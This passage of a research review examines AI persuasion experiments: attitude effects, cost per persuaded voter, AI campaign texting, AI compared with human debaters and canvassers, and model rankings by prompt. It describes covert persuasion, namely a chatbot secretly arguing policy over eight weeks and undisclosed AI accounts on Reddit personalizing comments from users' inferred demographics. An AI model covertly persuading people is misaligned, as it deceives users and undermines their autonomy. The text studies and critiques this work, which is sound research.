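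Moving to a newer model makes the comparison harder. Suppose an old model had an effect of 8 points, and a new one has an effect of 11 in a study two years later. The new model may be more persuasive, or the new participants may have been easier to persuade. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning some of the new participants to the old model. If its effect is now 10 points, the change of model accounts for only 1 of the 3 extra points. This requires access to the old model, so it helps if the original study included one with downloadable weights.

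A result such as "this chatbot moves people 8 points" may be out of date within months. A comparison between strategies can remain true as models improve, if it holds across several models. Even these comparisons need occasional retesting, because the best strategy in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues helped some models more than others.

### AI findings that independent teams have repeated

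The best-supported finding is that a short conversation with a chatbot changes the opinions people report immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the United Kingdom. Chen and colleagues, a separate team, found an effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale in the United States, which is equivalent to about 9 points on a 100-point scale (0.363 ÷ 4 × 100). The studies used different issues, prompts and models, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but the effects are clearly similar in size. Both teams found that part of the effect remained after about a month.

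The evidence that facts make chatbots more persuasive comes mainly from the British study and from Lin and colleagues' experiments in Canada and Poland. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent. The designs differed enough for their agreement to be useful, but a team without ties to either project should test the finding too.

An AI version of deep canvassing has also had some success. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about immigration or, as a placebo, about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, close to the average of 0.10 for human canvassers. However, the researchers measured this effect immediately after the conversation, while canvassing researchers typically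 wait several days.

This does not conflict with the British study, in which an instruction to use deep canvassing did worse than a simple instruction to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that deep canvassing works better than no persuasion at all, and other methods could still work better.

### Conflicting results on personalization and conversation

Results differ on whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has personal information about the person it is talking to. This information made little or no clear difference in the British study, in Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment or in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that the model was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents, and not detectably more persuasive without it.

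That contrast is weaker evidence for personalization than it appears, because one version can differ significantly from humans while the other does not, even if the two versions hardly differ from each other. The direct comparisons suggest that the kind of personal information researchers have supplied adds little. We can infer less from them about a chatbot that has talked with someone for months.

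Findings also differ on whether a conversation is more persuasive than a written message. In Britain, talking with GPT-4o moved people about 3 points further than reading a message it had written. Argyle and colleagues found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message.

Sample size may explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 people. Each experiment divided its participants into six groups of about 300. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 28 points, the margin of error for comparing two such groups is about 4.5 points. Adjusting for baseline opinions might reduce it to around 3. An experiment of that size could easily miss the 3-point advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found with a much larger sample.

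Meta-analyses combine studies that differ in these same ways. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. They found no significant difference on average, but the results varied widely. They attributed about three-quarters of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. One check for publication bias found that smaller studies produced systematically different results from larger ones, which is a possible sign of bias. Another found no sign of missing studies. Neither check is very reliable with only 12 estimates. An average across different models, topics and formats is also of little use for predicting what the next model will do.

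## From paid participants to ordinary life

Even a finding that several teams have repeated describes only the kind of people they studied. In AI persuasion tests, those are nearly always people who agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. A campaign or propagandist has to find an audience first. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, predicts in The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

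### Receiving a message and accepting it

Following the political scientist John Zaller, Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps. People must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. A survey experiment guarantees that participants receive the message, then measures whether they accept it. The effect on a whole population is the share who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on them, which is the canvassing formula in reverse.

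Suppose a campaign has a chatbot text a million voters. If 2% of them have a conversation with it and move 10 points on average, the average for the whole million rises by 0.2 points. A survey experiment in which every participant talks to the same chatbot would measure the 10-point effect.

A canvassing experiment measures the share of people canvassers reach (the contact rate) and the average effect on everyone assigned to be canvassed, whether or not they were reached (the intent-to-treat effect). An AI persuasion test in a paid survey has no real-world contact rate, so nobody can work out from its results how much the chatbot would sway an electorate.

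Field experiments can also show that a message has no effect when people are free to ignore it. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment without AI on about 148,000 Houston-area voters who were likely to distrust elections. Kousser and colleagues assigned roughly half to receive videos, texts, television spots, display ads and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. The campaign did not increase trust among the roughly 6,400 voters who answered a survey. Some voters assigned to receive the campaign presumably never looked at it, as would happen in a real campaign.

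### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting their attention. In their first survey experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. They used the 5-point effect to calculate costs.

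They ran ads through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to find people to talk to the chatbot. Ads costing $199.74 led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68 each. If every 100 conversations win over five people, each persuaded voter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

Offering people $1 to chat brought the cost down to $53 per persuaded voter. Recruiting them on Prolific brought it down to $48.

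Chen and colleagues used video ads that YouTube viewers cannot skip as the comparison. Campaign professionals told the team that these ads had cost about $50 per thousand views during the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. But participants in the survey experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in ordinary life. Their median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

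Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%. That reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points, so each persuaded voter costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100. They kept the chatbot's effect at its full survey size.

They acknowledge this difference and call the calculation a bounding exercise. It is reasonable as an estimate that deliberately favors the chatbot, and they still concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat. But other writers repeat the figures without stating the assumption behind them. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published range as $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the same range as a sign that persuasion is now, in theory, "dirt cheap".

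The table shows how much the result depends on the adjustment. The first row is Chen and colleagues' estimate, and the other rows are new calculations from their figures.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Cost per persuaded voter, video ads | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for ads, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $526 |
| 14% for ads, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $74 |

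Applying the experts' median to both reduces a 5-point effect to 0.7 points. The cost per persuaded voter is then about $7 for an ad ($0.05 ÷ 0.007) and about $526 for the chatbot ($3.68 ÷ 0.007).

Cutting the chatbot's effect by the same 86% may understate it, because the cut would partly count inattention twice. An ad loses much of its effect because viewers look away or think about something else, and the campaign pays for those views anyway. Someone who has clicked on an ad and typed a message to a chatbot is already attentive, and the $3.68 includes the cost of showing the ad to everyone who scrolled past.

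The chatbot's estimated effect should still be discounted somewhat. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific engaged more than people from Meta. Their cost estimate also counts everyone who wrote at least one message, whereas the median participant in the survey experiments wrote four. In the campaign that paid $1, 102 people wrote at least one message but only 73 wrote at least two. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

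Whatever the right discount for the chatbot, ads are about ten times cheaper if they keep 14% of their effect. The chatbot is cheaper only if ads keep less than about 1.4%. They could keep that little, since Kalla and Broockman estimated from 49 field experiments that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on general election votes. Chen and colleagues cite this work as a reason for choosing 1%, but it is also a reason to doubt that a chatbot would keep all of its effect.

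The exercise also counts anyone who comes to support the tuition policy as a vote gained, although people rarely choose a candidate based on one such issue. The models are now out of date, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer ones outperform campaign ads in survey experiments. A chatbot twice as persuasive would cost $37 per persuaded voter instead of $74, but getting people to talk to it would be just as hard.

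Getting people to talk to a chatbot may be the tighter limit. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered $1, and fewer than 1% of them wrote two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. They suspect that even this estimate is too high, because people respond better to a university than to other sponsors.

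### Campaigns that text with AI

During the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used chatbots to text voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the chatbots use campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used one in his campaign.

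Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. This is lower than the response rate, evidently because many replies go no further, and some people may also have received several texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a lower response rate from CBS News, 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign.

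These figures come from a company that sells the service and a campaign that used it. They are counts of replies, which may come mostly from people who already like the candidate. If the 1.7% who responded moved 10 points, about as much as participants in the large British study did, the average voter on the list would move 0.17 points. Less than half of that might remain after a month.

An effect this small could still be worthwhile, because texts are cheap and campaigns send millions of them. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which campaign texts increased turnout by 0.25 percentage points in 2018. The two figures measure different things, but they show roughly how large an effect researchers should expect when they test AI texting.

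Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has not worked at all in real elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the ads had won voters over late in the campaign, one would expect polls to have underestimated Republicans, but they underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is poor evidence about chatbots. Most of the money went to ads, which do not hold conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and there was no control group, so nobody knows whether Republicans would have done even worse without the ads. The low response rates are more convincing, and they support Tadepalli's other argument, that people in studies give chatbots attention that voters do not.

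### How people judge AI outreach

Voters might be even less willing to reply if they knew that a machine was writing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them. The campaign used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade, with both assigned at random.

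The table shows how much the answers changed, on seven-point scales, when the description mentioned a chatbot.

| Outcome | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
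| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for willingness to take part. People disapproved of the chatbot and thought less of the organization using it, but they were not detectably less willing to talk. This fits an anecdote from Andrew Missey, co-founder of the AI texting company Convos, who says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI.

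But stated willingness is a poor guide to behavior. The average answer was between 3.5 and 4 on the seven-point scale, which suggests far more interest than a 1.7% response rate does. Participants were also judging a description, and a real conversation might have raised or lowered their opinion.

Telling people that the aim was to persuade made them feel much more threatened, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that persuasion would bother people more when it came from an AI, but found no sign of this. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot. Chatbots might therefore reach some people who would not talk to a canvasser.

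Most AI persuasion tests would miss the damage to the organization's reputation because they measure only opinions on the issue under discussion. A chatbot could persuade people on immigration and still reduce support for the campaign. Santalucia told NPR that his clients avoid publicity partly because they do not know how the public will react.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The company behind a popular chatbot does not have to pay people to talk to it, because users start conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five competitors had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If such a company wanted to influence its users' politics, or someone tampered with its model, they would have little trouble reaching people. But most users would be asking about other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets, so the chatbot would have to wait for them to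 mention politics or bring it up itself.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested the gradual version of this strategy in a preregistered eight-week experiment. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to a chatbot that covertly argued about an economic policy, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a conversation about politics.

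The large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,050 people, and the margin of error for comparing two of them would be at most about 0.09 standard deviations. The estimated effect of covert persuasion was 0.034, so the true effect could be zero or a few times larger, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 0.36 of the open conversation.

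The covert chatbot's small effect is harder to explain. If only one user in ten mentioned the policy, an average effect of 1 point would mean 10 points among those who did, and low exposure would explain much of the gap. If nearly everyone mentioned it, covert arguments must be much weaker than open ones. The first explanation would be less reassuring, because a chatbot could raise the subject itself, though users might then notice the attempt to persuade them or switch to a competitor.

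The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may be easier to influence on subjects they discuss with chatbots more often. Even a 1-point effect could matter for a major chatbot, because if it held across ten million users, about 100,000 more of them would give the answer the chatbot's owner wanted. Still, the experiment gives much better evidence about everyday use than a survey experiment can, because participants chose what to talk about.

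### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not joined a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes their experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their thinking, they can award it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used semi-automated accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. They skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three kinds of AI comment:

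- For a generic comment, the AI saw only the post.
- For a personalized comment, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another AI had guessed them from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- For a "community aligned" comment, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The AI wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments, and the account posted each one after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. No user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

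Personalized AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The researchers ranked the personalized AI above 99% of the forum's users and 98% of its experts.

The random assignment supports comparisons among the three kinds of AI comment. Personalization made no clear difference, as in several of the survey experiments, and training a model on successful comments made the results worse. The comparison with humans is less reliable because human replies were not randomly assigned to posts. The researchers also chose which posts the AI could answer and used the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes hastily written comments.

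The researchers also discarded every post that was later deleted, whether by its author or someone else, which left 478 of the 1,061. If a comment affected whether the post was deleted, this would be differential attrition. Such attrition probably does not explain the whole gap between the AI and humans. If deletions were equally common in all three groups and none of the deleted posts would have earned the AI a delta, the AI's rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%, which are above the human rate.

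A delta comes from someone who was not paid to respond, so it is more natural than a survey rating. But it may mean only that a comment raised a point that person had overlooked. The experiment also avoided the problem of exposure by choosing a place where people ask strangers to change their minds, so its 18% figure is weak evidence about voters who have not asked for an argument.

The experiment is now better known for its lack of consent than for its findings. The researchers planned to tell the community after it ended. In April 2025 the forum's moderators made the experiment public and complained to the university, and the researchers decided not to publish their full results.

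### Realism and consent

The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the Reddit experiment, and the researchers had preregistered it. They kept it secret from Reddit users because paid participants know they are being observed, and because people may respond differently to a comment if they know an AI wrote it. The concern about disclosure is reasonable, since disclosing the chatbot's purpose weakens persuasion in survey experiments.

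The burden fell on people who had no say. They spent time answering what they took to be another person, and an AI guessed at their ethnicity and politics from their past posts. Other users read the comments too, so even an apology to the people who wrote the posts would not have reached everyone affected.

Canvassing researchers don't usually ask for consent to a visit either. Nobody in New Haven agreed in advance to hear a message about voting, and the Miami voters who agreed to take surveys did not know the visit was part of the same study. But a voter at the door can see that a stranger is trying to talk to them about an issue, and can end the conversation. Campaigns also knock on doors whether or not anyone studies them, so an experiment often changes only which people get a visit, whereas the researchers on Reddit created the deception themselves.

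Researchers could study AI texting as they study canvassing, by working with a campaign that already uses it. The campaign would tell voters in its first message that they were texting with an AI. NPR reports that North Dakota and California already require campaigns to disclose this, and Josh Justice, a peer-to-peer texting executive, told NPR that campaigns should do so immediately. Where the law requires disclosure, including it also makes the test more realistic.

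A conventional design would be impractical if only 1.7% of people reply. By the formula used for canvassing, it would need about 11 million survey responses to detect a 5-point effect among those who reply. A placebo conversation would solve most of this problem. Everyone on the list would get the same opening message, which would not mention the topic, and only those who answered would get the persuasive or the placebo conversation. Researchers would then need about 3,200 survey responses. They would have to text at least about 188,000 voters to get them, since some people who reply may not take the survey.

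In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on social media for a similar practical reason. Door-to-door canvassing is expensive, and canvassers cannot easily reach many groups of people.

A disclosed campaign test cannot show how a hidden persuader could affect people. To study hidden persuasion, researchers can recruit people who agree to use a chatbot without knowing the study's exact purpose, let them talk about whatever they like, and explain the deception afterwards. The eight-week experiment shows that such a study can run long enough to resemble ordinary use. Participants still know they are in a study, but researchers don't have to involve anyone who hasn't agreed to take part.

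## Comparing AI with human persuaders

A campaign choosing between canvassers and a chatbot needs to know which will persuade more of the people it talks to. Researchers have compared AI with humans many times, but the humans have ranged from ordinary internet users to world championship debaters. The meaning of "more persuasive than humans" therefore depends on who the humans were, how they prepared, and whether they wrote, typed or spoke.

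### Choosing the humans

Early comparisons often held AI to a low standard. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) point out that studies in which AI matched human persuasion on political issues took the human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing websites. They note that such messages can be poor, and they collected messages from professional political consultants for their own study.

Comparing AI with more skilled people helps only if the researchers measure persuasion. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters scored each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 contestants. But the raters judged who had debated better, not whether their own views had changed. Chen and colleagues note that judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely match its measured effect on attitudes.

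### Debaters, canvassers and laypeople

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. In their four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with either AI models or one of 295 human persuaders.

The first three experiments measured attitudes toward ten policy positions in the United Kingdom. Software randomly assigned each participant to a persuasive AI, a human persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. They chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated the policy on three 0–100 questions before and after.

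| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Recruited through Prolific | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who had won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Chose their issues, researched them and held about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations; received the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

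The humans persuaded people. The canvassers, for example, moved attitudes 6.9 points further than a neutral chat did, but the AI moved them about twice as far.

AI's lead over debaters was little more than half its lead over laypeople, so the choice of humans matters. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the experts' results, because they could win cash bonuses of £1,000 and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. Lack of practice might explain some of AI's lead over them. The debaters' practice conversations took about an hour and a half in total and gave them no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The canvassers had no live practice, which may be one reason they did no better than the tournament winners.

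In the second experiment, 43 debaters received coaching. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The team found little sign that the average hid a few exceptional individuals. Their statistical model detected no real differences in persuasiveness among the debaters, so they assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the figure for all the groups combined. On that assumption, a debater three standard deviations above the mean, roughly one in 700, would be only 2.1 points more persuasive than the average debater, less than half of what they would need to match the AI.

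Because matching was live, a human persuader had to be free before a conversation could start, so people assigned to a human were less likely to get a partner. Canvassing researchers would recognize this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it did not change who entered the analysis. After matching, 3.5% to 5.0% of participants dropped out before giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, fewer dropped out after talking to an AI than after talking to a human. The team therefore recalculated the results after discarding enough of the AI's most favorable conversations to make up for the difference, and the AI was still more persuasive.

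### Holding AI to human speed and length

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages.

The delay was easy to set, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The team therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on how long its messages had been so far:

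new target = (51 − *p* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here 51 is the word count the team was aiming for, *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected, and *m* is the model's average message length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

When held to human speed and length, the models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message. They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, which left them with no detectable advantage over the coached debaters.

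Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7 points.

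Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team found no clear difference between AI and humans. Because the team assigned the slower version at random, we can be confident that its restrictions reduced persuasion. The evidence that the number of claims explains this reduction is weaker, because the restrictions changed speed, length and content together.

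The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

The chat software may have widened the gap. It blocked copying and pasting to stop people from submitting AI-written text, and it prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Campaign workers who text voters can paste in prepared answers, so they might come closer to the AI's speed than these persuaders did.

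### Asking for a donation

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and chose a charity the firm knew well, Save the Children, for which it had raised money from 2016 to 2023. After a typed conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

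The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

The team describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The direct difference between the two, 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), is more reliable.

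The AI's better performance is harder to explain. The researchers had told it to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire, including helping them plan and stirring their emotions. The researchers acknowledge that participants who were convinced may have rated their conversation partner highly on everything.

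The stakes were also much lower than in the firm's usual work. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a real decision, but a much easier one than giving a stranger your bank details.

### Typing is not canvassing

The canvassers in both experiments typed to paid participants, without using their voices or faces, so neither experiment tested canvassing itself. In the attitude experiment, the canvassers were professional fundraisers but had to argue about political issues they had not chosen. Their experience with thousands of conversations may be of limited use in a chat window.

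Canvassers would lag behind the AI by less than the debaters did, because they speak instead of typing. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at around 150. The deep canvassing conversations about immigration averaged 11 minutes, so a canvasser who did half the talking would say roughly 800 words. A debater who typed six messages of average length would write about 320 words, and the AI about 1,760. Talking would therefore close perhaps a third of the gap in words, though voters could not reread what they heard.

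Deep canvassers rely more on personal stories than on giving a lot of information. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. This is weak evidence against the idea that the humans did worse because they chose the wrong approach. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, and a story typed in 54-word messages may be much less effective than one told in person.

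Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that voice and presence may add less to persuasion than one would expect. One study found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and *Listen for a change?* found that skilled listening on a video call did not increase persuasion. Neither study compared the same live conversation in person and in writing, so the question is still open.

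Results from separate studies of AI and human persuaders are hard to compare because the studies measure attitudes at different times. Deep canvassing has an average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved people by about 14 points. Canvassing researchers usually wait several days before measuring attitudes, but the AI's effect was measured within minutes and had mostly faded by the follow-up months later.

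The experiments show that current AI models changed reported attitudes more than motivated human experts did in typed conversations with paid strangers. This result is directly relevant to campaigns, which already text voters and can choose whether a person or a chatbot writes the replies.

A fair comparison of canvassers and chatbots at the doorstep could adapt the placebo design. After confirming the voter's name, the canvasser would learn whether to hold the persuasive conversation, hand over a tablet running the chatbot, or talk about something unrelated. Canvassers would need training on the issue and a pretested script, and the final survey would have to be separate from the visit, as in Miami.

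This design would show which conversation is more persuasive, but not which method would win over more voters. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign a whole list of voters to ordinary canvassing, ordinary AI texting or neither, and compare the intent-to-treat effects. If canvassers reach 25% of their list and 1.7% of voters reply to a chatbot, as in one campaign in 2026, each AI conversation would have to be about 15 times as persuasive for AI texting to have the same average effect. AI texting could still be better value because it costs much less per voter.

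### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues at Yale compared chatbots with videos instead of live persuaders. In their December 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a teacher's three-minute video had nearly the same effect. The comparison was demanding because they had picked a video that had done well in earlier research.

The second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign ads. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who agreed with the position.

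| Position | Chatbot | Ad |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Restroom access for transgender people | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Averaged over the three issues, the chatbot and the ads were equally persuasive on this measure. On the full five-point scale, the ads did slightly better.

Three members of the team reported a different result in March 2026. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* covers two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models. The first, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On immigration, each of the four chatbots raised support more than the ad did, by an average of 20.3 points compared with 13.5 for the ad.

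The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the ad, so the researchers used the ad's 2025 result. Adjusting for differences between the two samples lowered the ad's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, a large correction for samples that were broadly similar. The chatbots' average of 13.6 points is higher than either figure.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, but had no ad for comparison. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view. Among people who had opposed in-state tuition, the models raised support by 19 to 31 points. These figures can't be compared with the ad's 13.5 points, which is an average over supporters and opponents. The claim that the three newest models outperform ads is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from their predecessors'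 success.

### Which model is most persuasive?

Claude models had the largest average effect in both experiments, and Grok had the smallest. In November the averages were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. However, each average combines results from a prompt that simply asked the model to persuade and the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British study.

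| Model | Simple prompt (pp) | Facts-and-evidence prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the simple prompt and last with the facts-and-evidence prompt. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with that prompt in August, so the result was probably not a fluke. A developer or regulator who tested only one prompt could get the ranking badly wrong.

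To look for an explanation, the researchers had another AI rate the November conversations for ten persuasion strategies. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-5 hedged more, asked fewer questions about the participant's situation and less often urged people to act. Attitudes changed less in conversations with more hedging and changed most in those with calls to action. But a chatbot may call for action mainly when someone already agrees with it, so persuasion could be causing the calls to action instead of the reverse.

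In the Yale results, citing named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with persuasion. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that more claims mean more persuasion, but the two measures differ, since a chatbot can make many checkable claims without naming a source. Still, the Yale results are a good reason to doubt that adding facts helps every model.

### Why did chatbots overtake the ads?

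The Yale researchers attribute the change since early 2025 to more capable models. The immigration results are the best test of this explanation because both teams used the same 43-second ad and asked the same question.

| Measure | Persuader | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in share agreeing (pp) | Chatbot | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Increase in share agreeing (pp) | Ad | 19.1 | 13.5 |
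| Change on five-point scale | Chatbot | 0.476 | 0.569 |
| Change on five-point scale | Ad | 0.510 | 0.415 |

Measured by the share of participants agreeing, chatbots overtook the ad entirely because the ad's effect fell. On the five-point scale, about half of the change came from the ad and half from the chatbots. The ad itself had not changed, so its effect must have fallen because of chance, different participants or different political circumstances. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 5.6 points, which is about 2.4 times its standard error.

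The August participants were already somewhat more favorable to the tuition policy than the earlier ones, which left fewer people to win over. If they were harder to persuade, the chatbots must have improved to achieve the same effect as before. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the chatbots had become more persuasive relative to the ad, as long as the change in participants affected both about equally.

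But the chatbots' instructions had changed along with the models. The 2025 prompts drew on training materials for canvassers and told Claude to show compassion, listen and keep each reply under 60 words. The 2026 study dropped the word limit. The chatbot's output in a typical conversation rose from 287 words in the earlier immigration experiment to 614 in August.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that restricting AI to short, slow messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over skilled humans. The Yale team may have unintentionally imposed one of these limits in 2025, since Claude's replies were short, though they arrived quickly. Length could account for much of the apparent progress between models, but it can't fully explain persuasiveness, because GPT-5 wrote far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November and was less persuasive on average.

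Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to an old or a new model, each with the old or the new prompt, and showing others the same ad. They should also use more than one ad per issue, because a chatbot that beats one 43-second video might not beat a better one. The chatbots also had several minutes to persuade participants, while the immigration ad in August achieved two-thirds of their effect in less than a minute.

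## Persuasion tests run by AI developers

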